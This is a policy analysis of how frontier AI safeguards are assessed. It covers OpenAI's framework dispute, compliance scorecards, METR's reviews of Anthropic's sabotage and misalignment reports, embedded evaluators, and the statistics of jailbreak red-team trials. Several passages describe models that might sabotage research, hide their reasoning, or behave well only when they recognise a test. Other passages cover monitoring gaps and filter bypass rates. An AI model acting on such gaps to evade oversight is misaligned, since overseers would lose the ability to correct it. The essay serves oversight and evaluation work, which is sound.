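The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also led to a dispute over whether one of OpenAI's requirements applied at all. For models that are High in cybersecurity, the framework has a table that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, when many of OpenAI's own staff and systems use the model. Misalignment here means that the model itself might act harmfully, for example by sabotaging research. The safeguards column sets no further condition, but the risk column mentions one. It describes a model that could defeat OpenAI's oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction.

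In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that this wording was ambiguous. It had meant that a model needs the misalignment safeguards only if it has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so on this reading the model did not need those safeguards.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule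 before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The critics have the better case on the table's wording. Readers will look in the safeguards column for what OpenAI must do, and the second condition isn't there. But another table in the framework lists a misalignment report for High models as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, which suggests that OpenAI had both conditions in mind.

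An appendix suggests a way to reconcile the passages. It lists several claims that could show that safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, including that the model cannot act autonomously. On this reading, the requirement applies to every High model, and OpenAI can meet it by showing before deployment that the model lacks this ability. This shifts the burden of proof, because if autonomy were a condition for the requirement, OpenAI would need no misalignment safeguards until it found that a model was autonomous.

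This difference mattered because the evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not be adequate for a report on misalignment safeguards. The test results were mixed. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage cyber operations. OpenAI's demanding definition of long-range autonomy requires a model to carry out something like an entire cyberattack without direction.

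OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it did not apply the same caution to the other condition, autonomy. Doing so would probably have triggered the misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading.

In February, OpenAI promised to clarify its meaning in future versions of the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still promised a revision, although the company had by then expanded its monitoring and slowed some training. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework had set no safeguard standard for that level, only a commitment to halt further development until OpenAI had specified one.

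## What appears when outsiders judge each safeguard separately?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whether they have met their safeguard standards, but outsiders also judge the companies. Some researchers score many companies against one list of questions, using only what the companies have published. Others get confidential material from a single company and examine its argument that a risk is low. Both groups have found gaps that a reader would not guess from the overall score or conclusion.

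### Eight promises, thirty yes-or-no questions

The government created no mechanism to monitor compliance when companies signed the 2023 White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. For each of the 16 signatories, they checked whether information the company itself had made public by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what each excerpt described. They made 480 yes-or-no judgements in total and did not count leaks or press reports as evidence.

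The companies scored 53% on average, although Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract on the conference's website. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four. Companies did particularly poorly on the commitment on model weights. Its three indicators cover cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who has access. The average score on these was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

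Sixteen companies were each judged on three indicators, and 17% of those 48 judgements, or eight, were positive. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were the only companies with any positive judgements. Each had at least one of the eight, so at most one company could have had all three. At least four of the five therefore had public evidence for some parts of the commitment but not others. All five could have cited real evidence if a customer had asked whether they protected their model weights.

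A journalist who compared only the total scores would miss this. If every indicator counts equally, as the overall scores suggest, weight security makes up a tenth of the total, and a company with no evidence for it could still score 90%. Meta scored zero on weight security but at least 60% overall, which put it among the top six.

Some of the indicators also still contain several parts, because Wang and colleagues kept the White House's wording to stay faithful to the promises. One indicator, for example, covers support for the education and training of students and workers, and a company could support students alone. Other indicators are hard to fail, such as whether a company advances AI safety research. The researchers wrote more specific criteria as they found disagreements during scoring. They chose yes-or-no answers to reduce subjectivity, though they concede that these leave out useful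 detail. They also released the supporting information so that others could score the companies differently.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers did not find public documents good enough to show that the company had kept that part of its promise, but the safeguard may still exist. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, and they have the most reason to withhold information about weight security. Wang and colleagues accept that security concerns may keep a company from describing its insider threat programme. The 17% is therefore a poor estimate of how many of these safeguards existed, and some of the difference between weight security and the other commitments may reflect secrecy.

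Some zeros may also belong to companies that had little to protect. The researchers note that the commitment on model weights is a poor fit for signatories that largely do not develop models. A defence assessor could mark such a requirement as not applicable and count it as met, but on this scorecard the company gets a zero.

A positive score can also be wrong, because it rests on the company's own documents and is therefore a self-declaration about one safeguard. Five companies earned points for weight security, but nobody tested whether their access limits worked. A company that describes its safeguards well will outscore one that has better safeguards but describes them badly.

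The researchers still have a good argument for scoring silence as zero. The companies made these promises publicly, and they could probably disclose a little more without weakening their security, such as whether they have an insider threat programme at all. The scores best support the modest conclusion that, at the end of 2024, the public had no documented basis for believing that most signatories had kept the commitment on weights. Some companies have since published more. Anthropic's ASL-3 report, which came out five months after the researchers' cut-off, describes the company's access controls in some detail.

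### What the 2026 letter grades leave out

A more recent scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. It has 37 indicators in six domains. Instead of answering yes or no to each indicator, seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain, and the institute averaged their grades. The four highest-ranked companies did as follows:

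| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ |

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

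Anthropic's C+ is an average that includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, the domain that covers a company's strategy for preventing AI catastrophes and its internal monitoring and control of its models. Averaging lets a high grade for openness offset a low grade for control. If the institute had graded each company by its weakest domain instead, Anthropic would have lost its lead over OpenAI, and both would have received a D+. Google DeepMind would have received a D, and the other six companies an F.

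The letter grades also make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition to a C with a score of 2.28, which was 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04. If each of the seven experts graded all six domains and every grade counted equally, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step, such as from C to C+, would have kept OpenAI at a C+, and raising about six would have lifted Anthropic to a B−.

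Each domain grade itself combines several indicators. The experts chose their own weights within each domain, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can reweight the six domains but not the 37 indicators. A company could improve its information-sharing grade without adding a safeguard, because that domain's ten indicators include whether the company took part in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

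None of the 37 indicator titles mentions the security of model weights. The experts may have considered it under "Risk Treatment", one of the four indicators for safety frameworks, but a reader cannot tell from the grade. Readers therefore cannot use the index to check whether companies have improved on the commitment for which Wang and colleagues found the least evidence.

Expert grading has an advantage over yes-or-no scoring because an expert can distinguish a token bug bounty from a generous one. The institute also publishes the evidence it gave the panel, so readers can look up a particular safeguard. But few people who see "C+" in a headline will go through more than 80 pages of grading sheets.

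### METR's first review: sixteen claims, sixteen verdicts

Scorecards like these depend on what companies choose to publish or disclose in surveys. But since 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from Anthropic's models, with access to material that the company withheld from the public.

The first report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low, but not fully negligible, for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. METR assessed the report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For this review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal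 review, sample data from its tests of the models' behaviour, and evidence behind an earlier decision about Claude Opus 4's autonomy.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions on which the argument depended. One concerned the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, which people can read for signs of bad intent. If training has penalised the model for writing down suspicious thoughts, it may learn to leave them out, which makes the reasoning less informative. Anthropic first said that the amount of such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR would probably not have discovered this by asking about the overall level of risk. METR could do less to check the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's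 responses, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the responses.

METR's review gives a separate verdict on each of 16 claims and rates the reasoning and information behind almost all of them. METR agreed with 14 claims and "mostly" agreed with two: that Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR found a significant problem with Anthropic's reasoning on both. For example, a model might learn to recognise a test without ever writing down that it has done so, and it would then behave well only when someone was checking.

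METR nonetheless agreed that the sabotage risk was very low. It thought these problems mattered less because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. A reader who heard only that METR agreed would miss the two weaker claims, but anyone who looked at the tables could find them in a minute. The review is close to the profile that security audits could publish but usually don't.

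### Agreement with the conclusion, doubts about the argument

The gap between the overall verdict and the support for its parts widened in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version and other non-public evidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment of the model had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

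The weeks after a release provide real evidence, but a developer has to decide whether to release before it has that evidence. If the conclusion depends partly on how the release went, the same argument would have been weaker when the developer made that decision.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, shows the widest gap between a conclusion and its support. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. The reviewers found that this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and they considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in such a small sample.

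METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only that evidence. But METR also had results from its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. It therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but called the company's evidence inadequate. A verdict of just "agree" or "disagree" would have either given Anthropic too much credit or suggested that the model was dangerous.

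For both of these reports, METR published one review of the version it first received and another of Anthropic's revised version, and it recommends that readers use the earlier review. Publishing both is useful because a review of only the corrected version wouldn't show outsiders what the company got wrong before someone checked.

### A low-risk verdict that rests on one leg

In its next risk report, a 186-page document published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR's review of the misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was less thorough than the earlier reviews and relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review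 or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, which is meant to give a model good aims. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone with only the public report would have overrated that safeguard.

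The conclusion can hold despite so many doubts because one very strong reason can be enough to believe that a risk is low, whereas a compound requirement is met only when every part of it is met. A model will not cause a catastrophe if it lacks the ability, if it has no inclination to, or if people and safeguards stop it in time.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an argument of this kind, with eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Three are about whether the models are misaligned and how much harm would be likely to result. Another two are that Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned, though prevention is only "somewhat likely" for misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere.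 The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

An argument with several supports is valuable because it can still hold if one fails. On METR's reading, the argument relied mostly on the models' limited capability, and developers are working to make models more capable. The made-up numbers below show how two companies with the same "low" rating could be in very different positions. The risk is the product of the three chances.

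| | Model could cause a catastrophe | It would try | Safeguards would not stop it | Risk now | Risk once a model is capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4 |
| Company B | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 400 |

Both companies could truthfully report the same risk today. When a new model has the ability, company A's risk rises a thousandfold and company B's tenfold. The calculation probably understates the new risk for both, because it keeps the other two chances fixed, and a more capable model may also be better at getting past safeguards.

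This part of the argument already shows signs of weakening. In 2025, the first of Anthropic's three key claims was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. None of the eight main claims in the August 2026 report is such a general claim about unreliability, and the first is only about covert capabilities. A model's limits have also become harder to demonstrate. In its first review, METR recommended that Anthropic develop ways to find the limits of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests for automated research have since saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the tests to show what the models cannot do.

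It is reasonable to rely on limited capabilities while they last. For an early model, they may be the best-supported reason to consider the risk low, and a company that waited for proof of good alignment might never release anything. But a verdict that depends on them holds only while the models lack the relevant capabilities, and the rating should include that condition. For example, it could read, "The risk is low because these models cannot yet do X; we have not shown that our safeguards would be enough if they could." In 2025, METR similarly suggested that Anthropic make clear which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

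A review of one section also gives no assurance about the others. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports concern misalignment and automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the filters that look for dangerous content, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The company then raised its past risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. During those eleven months, a list of safeguards that included the classifiers would have looked complete even to the people who wrote it.

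### Assessors inside the companies

The companies and their evaluators have since agreed on closer access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator might want it. Outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release, when the company may already have been using it internally for a long time. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Testing the model can't show this, so an outsider without access to the company must either leave it unchecked or take the company's word for it.

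Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six-person team uses the company's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over the October review but can still require narrow redactions. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so "independent evaluators have access" is true of all of them even though their access and publication rights differ.

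OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI. They publish their own findings, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The work differs a great deal from one assessor to another:

| Assessor | Company | Time | Subject |
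|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Eleven weeks for its first assessment | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will look for such behaviour in training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of its models. The team will also study whether a person reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower task, in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Even if they found the tests excellent, the public would learn nothing new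 about who can copy OpenAI's model weights.

OpenAI's programme also complies only partly with a promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and welcomes their investigations, but argues that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge, though it may well satisfy the separate promise OpenAI made under the White House accord in September. OpenAI can therefore truthfully say it has embedded outside assessors, and a reader who remembers Altman's words may assume those assessors have the same access as employees.

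### Scope, redactions and delays

Limiting a review to an agreed scope can be reasonable, because six people cannot examine everything at a company the size of OpenAI, and a narrow question is more likely to get a clear answer. But readers may mistake a narrow check for a broad one. In September 2026, for example, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. It had access to the model for ten business days and studied whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). According to the published summary, METR did not try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assess the model's alignment. The sentence "METR evaluated the model before release" would be true in a press release, but many readers would assume that the evaluation covered both compliance and alignment.

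The first results of METR's work inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, show what deeper access can add. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that reported only the first of these separate findings would omit the one relevant to what it should do next.

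The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can check only some of the evidence behind that estimate.

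Redactions like these hide the support for a conclusion, much as a single verdict hides the parts of a requirement. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Apollo Research secured a similar right at OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it considers essential. If an assessor may not mention such limits, readers may be unable to tell a restricted report from an unrestricted one.

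A developer may have good reason to delay a report on a safeguard until it has fixed the weakness the report describes. But if the report comes out after the company has released its next model, customers and officials cannot use it to judge that release, and the safeguard may have changed by then. They would at least know that findings exist if they received a short notice that the assessment had ended and the company had asked for a delay.

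Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although the company gave it free use of its models. METR therefore avoids the dependence on fees that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat, but it is not fully independent, because it needs Anthropic's cooperation if it wants to do another assessment. So far METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic's evidence in public, sometimes severely. However, Gujarat's reformed system assigned auditors to plants at random, while AI developers still choose their evaluators and agree with them on what to examine.

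## What evidence would each part of an AI safeguard requirement need?

Even an assessor who works inside a company has to decide what would count as proof of each safeguard. Access logs can show whether a second person approved every request to open the model weights, but not whether a filter blocks questions about biological weapons. Each part of a requirement needs its own evidence, so someone has to list the parts before choosing the evidence.

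The 2023 commitment on model weights covers limited access, a programme to detect insider threats and a secure environment. A developer can limit access by restricting it to people whose jobs require it and by requiring a second person to approve each use. An assessor would check these separately. A secure environment involves dozens of measures, including a limit on how fast data can leave the servers, which an assessor can test.

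A four-part requirement on misuse, modelled on Anthropic's deployment standard, might read: "The developer prevents misuse of its models for biological weapons by filtering requests in real time, monitoring conversations afterwards, vetting users who are exempt from the filters, and quickly repairing weaknesses."

### Principles and safety cases

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for judging safeguards against misuse. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against which attackers, lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. This order helps with compound requirements because a developer that writes down its claim before testing can't quietly narrow it to the parts that passed.

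Under the AI Security Institute's principles, developers can provide evidence about individual safeguards or about all of them together, and the last of the five steps produces one overall decision. A developer could therefore follow every step and still publish a single verdict that hides a gap. The principles also exclude protection against model theft, so an assessor has to use methods from ordinary security auditing for the parts of a requirement that cover model weights.

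The last step resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal start of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes a case that the model lacks a dangerous ability from a case that safeguards control a model that has it. METR's agreement with Anthropic about misalignment rested mostly on limited model ability. Once a developer can no longer argue that its model's ability is limited, it needs good evidence for each safeguard.

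*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the AI assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold. The paper divides this claim into smaller ones and lists the evidence for each, so a reader can see which claim lacks evidence. One of the smaller claims is that the testers are more capable than the amateurs they stand in for, and the evidence includes the testers' credentials and the large sums they earn for getting past the safeguards.

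But a claim can have evidence listed under it and still be poorly supported. The only evidence that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month is the developer's own policy of doing so. Several other claims rest on "expert assessment" alone. These entries are placeholders in an illustration, and a real case would presumably contain more, but an assessor who checked only that every claim had some evidence listed would pass them all.

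Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They argue that safety cases for frontier AI focus too much on tests around the time of release. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument that it is safe. The criticism applies only partly to Clymer and colleagues. Their safety case starts from a finished assistant, but they require testing to continue after release.

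### What would show that each part is in place?

The two tables below apply this approach to the two requirements. The numbers are illustrative, and a developer would need to choose and justify its own before testing.

| Misuse | Real-time filters | Later monitoring | Vetting of trusted users | Speed of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact claim** | Fewer than 1% of test requests for listed weapons information get a harmful answer | Monitors flag at least 90% of harmful conversations within a day | Every user exempt from the filters has passed vetting | The developer blocks every serious jailbreak within ten days of the first report |
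| **Systems covered** | Every model, product and partner platform on a dated list | The same list, with any traffic the monitors cannot see | Every account and access key with an exemption | Every system that has filters |
| **Evidence of design** | Blocked topics and filter settings | What the monitors scan and who reads the alerts | Vetting criteria and list of exemptions | Written procedure and staff on call |
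| **Operating evidence** | New requests sent to the live system | Planted conversations that should raise an alert | A vetting file for every exemption, and mock applications that should fail | Dated record of every report, fix and retest |
| **Who must observe it** | Outside testers who choose their own requests | Assessor who can read logs and alerts | Assessor who can read customer files | Assessor with the incident records, who also asks the people who reported jailbreaks |
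| **Result that fails it** | One harmful answer in 299 independent trials | One miss in 29 planted conversations | One exemption without a file | One late repair, or one that did not hold |
| **When it expires** | New model, filter or setting, or after six months | New monitor or change in the data kept, or after six months | New exemption or change of criteria, or after six months | Change of procedure or staff, or after six months |

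| Model weights | Access by job need | Two-person authorisation | Limits on copying | Insider threat detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact claim** | Only people with a current work reason can reach the weights | Nobody can open the weights unless a second person approves that request | A full copy could not leave the servers before staff noticed | Security staff would notice an employee's attempt to take the weights within a day |
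| **Systems covered** | Every copy of the weights, including backups and partners' copies | Every copy of the weights, including backups and partners' copies | Every route by which data can leave | Everyone with access, including contractors, administrators and security staff |
| **Evidence of design** | Access list with a reason for each name | Settings that enforce approval, and a list of exceptions | Size of the weights, the limit, and the expected time to an alert | Monitoring rules, staffing, and who monitors the security staff |
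| **Operating evidence** | Actual permissions compared with the list | Every access in the logs matched to an approval, and a solo attempt that the system should refuse | Measured traffic, and a harmless test transfer that should trigger an alert | Unannounced exercises, and records of how staff handled real alerts |
| **Who must observe it** | Assessor who can query the systems directly | Assessor who can query the systems directly | Security specialist with access to the network | Small cleared team, with few employees told in advance |
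| **Result that fails it** | One permission without a current reason | One access without an approval | One test transfer that raises no alert | One exercise that nobody notices in time |
| **When it expires** | After three months, since people change jobs | New exception or access system, or after six months | New route, limit or model, or after six months | Change in the team or its rules, or after six months |

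Documents and interviews can provide enough evidence for the design row, but not for the row below it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, likewise says that reviewing a safety argument reveals little about how a safeguard performs under stress, because the documents describe how the developer intended it to work.

The row on systems covered is easy to neglect. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit may examine the best-behaved version and miss a riskier one. Anthropic notes that its offline monitoring is subject to limits on what data it may keep. Developers who make claims about monitoring should therefore state which traffic their monitoring doesn't cover.

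Results expire because small changes can invalidate them. Brundage and colleagues give examples such as relaxing a filter's threshold, swapping in a different filter, giving the model a new tool and sending some users to a different model. The six-month figure comes from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR does not present as a recommendation. The draft would have a developer repeat its full risk assessment for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic promised in 2025 to reassess its safeguards at least once a year, but a gap like the eleven-month one in its classifiers could begin and end between two yearly reviews.

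Some of the observers could be the company's own staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists access controls, logging, monitoring and weight protection among the subjects internal auditors could cover. These auditors already have clearance and can check every month. But Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance by itself.

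### Why 300 clean trials support a failure rate below 1%

The filter column requires 299 trials without a harmful answer. Suppose each test request independently has a chance *p* of getting a harmful answer. The chance that *n* requests all come back clean is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this is 0.99^300, or just under 5%. So if the filter failed at least 1% of the time, a clean run of 300 would happen at most about one time in twenty.

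Statisticians call the highest failure rate that passes this test the 95% upper bound. It is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, a shortcut called the rule of three. A 95% upper bound of 1% does not mean there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on how good the filter seemed before the test.

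Supporting a claim of a lower failure rate takes many more trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that an upper bound of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, 0.1% takes about 3,000, and 0.001% takes about 300,000. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would still get a clean result 59% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a failure rate of 1% but very little evidence against 0.1%.

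If one of 299 trials produces a harmful answer, the test no longer supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, though it doesn't prove that the rate is above 1%. To support the claim again, the developer would need 473 trials with only one failure. Until then, an assessor should record "not shown". NIST's "other than satisfied" similarly covers safeguards that a company may have but cannot prove. The developer also has to fix the number of trials in advance. If a filter fails 1% of the time and the developer may restart the test up to 20 times, the developer has about a 64% chance of getting a clean run.

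A failure rate below 1% may not be low enough, either. At a rate of 1%, someone who makes 299 independent requests has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Whether that matters depends on the threat. Anthropic is mainly concerned about someone who needs dozens of good answers over weeks or months, and one leaked answer is of limited use to that person. The claim should therefore specify whether the failure rate is for single answers, whole conversations or sustained attempts.

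### When clean trials show less than they seem to

The rule of three requires independent trials, but test requests are often variants of the same question. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an automated test with 10,000 examples, of which the filters blocked 99.7%. Anthropic made the examples by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions, so each question appeared about 400 times. A filter that detects the subject of a question will probably block most of its variants, so 400 variants provide much less evidence than 400 unrelated questions.

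Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *m* = 400 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is about 41, so the 10,000 examples are equivalent to roughly 244 independent ones. Anthropic did not publish ρ, which could be higher or lower, or how the 30 or so failures were distributed. If they all came from one question, the filters failed about 7.5% of the time on that question.

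When attackers learn from each refusal, their attempts are not independent or a random sample. Kaur therefore counts a tester's whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred requests. To bound the share of successful campaigns at 1%, a developer would need to run about 300 separate campaigns, each with a different tester or a fresh start, and all of them would have to fail.

A few skilled campaigns can still be strong evidence if they would probably have found a weakness. Suppose a team breaks 90% of badly protected models and 10% of well-protected ones. Its failure to break a new model is then nine times as likely if the model is well protected (90%) as if it is badly protected (10%). If the team breaks 85% of well-protected models too, the ratio falls to 1.5. The developer can estimate the team's success rate on badly protected models by giving it a version of the model known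 to be weak. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such versions but almost never publish how often their testers break them.

The system in Anthropic's largest human test differed considerably from the one it deployed. Of 339 people who got past the filters on one question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. The test used earlier filters trained on chemical weapons, while the filters on Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones. The deployed filters were also smaller and set to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic warns in its report that the deployed system might be less robust than these results imply.

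Even a perfect test of the right filter applies only to the kind of requests in the test. Kaur compared two public test sets with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. Some difference is expected, because the real queries were ordinary conversations and the tests are meant to resemble attacks. No large public collection of real attacks exists, so nobody outside the companies can measure how well the tests represent them. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and running more trials would not correct for that.

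### Planted tests, repair times and complete logs

A filter produces results all day, but a monitor or an insider threat team may go months without a real case. If a developer reports that its monitors found nothing, there may have been nothing to find, or the monitors may not work. An assessor can test the monitors by planting cases. If they flag all of 29 independent planted conversations, the assessor can be 95% confident that their miss rate on such conversations is below 10%.

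Insider exercises are harder to repeat, because each one takes planning and employees soon learn to expect them. A company that ran four in a year and noticed every one could still be missing as many as 53% of such attempts, the exact upper bound for four trials. The exercises therefore can't support a claim like "at least 90%", but they are still worth running because a single miss would reveal a serious gap.

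Evidence of how quickly a developer repairs weaknesses must include dates, and the measured time depends on which date comes first. Suppose someone secretly uses a jailbreak from March, another person reports it on 1 June, and the developer blocks it on 4 June. The developer fixed the weakness three days after the report, but by then it had been open for about three months. Jailbreaks that nobody reports are missing from the record. A developer should therefore publish both the repair time and its best estimate of how long the weakness was open.

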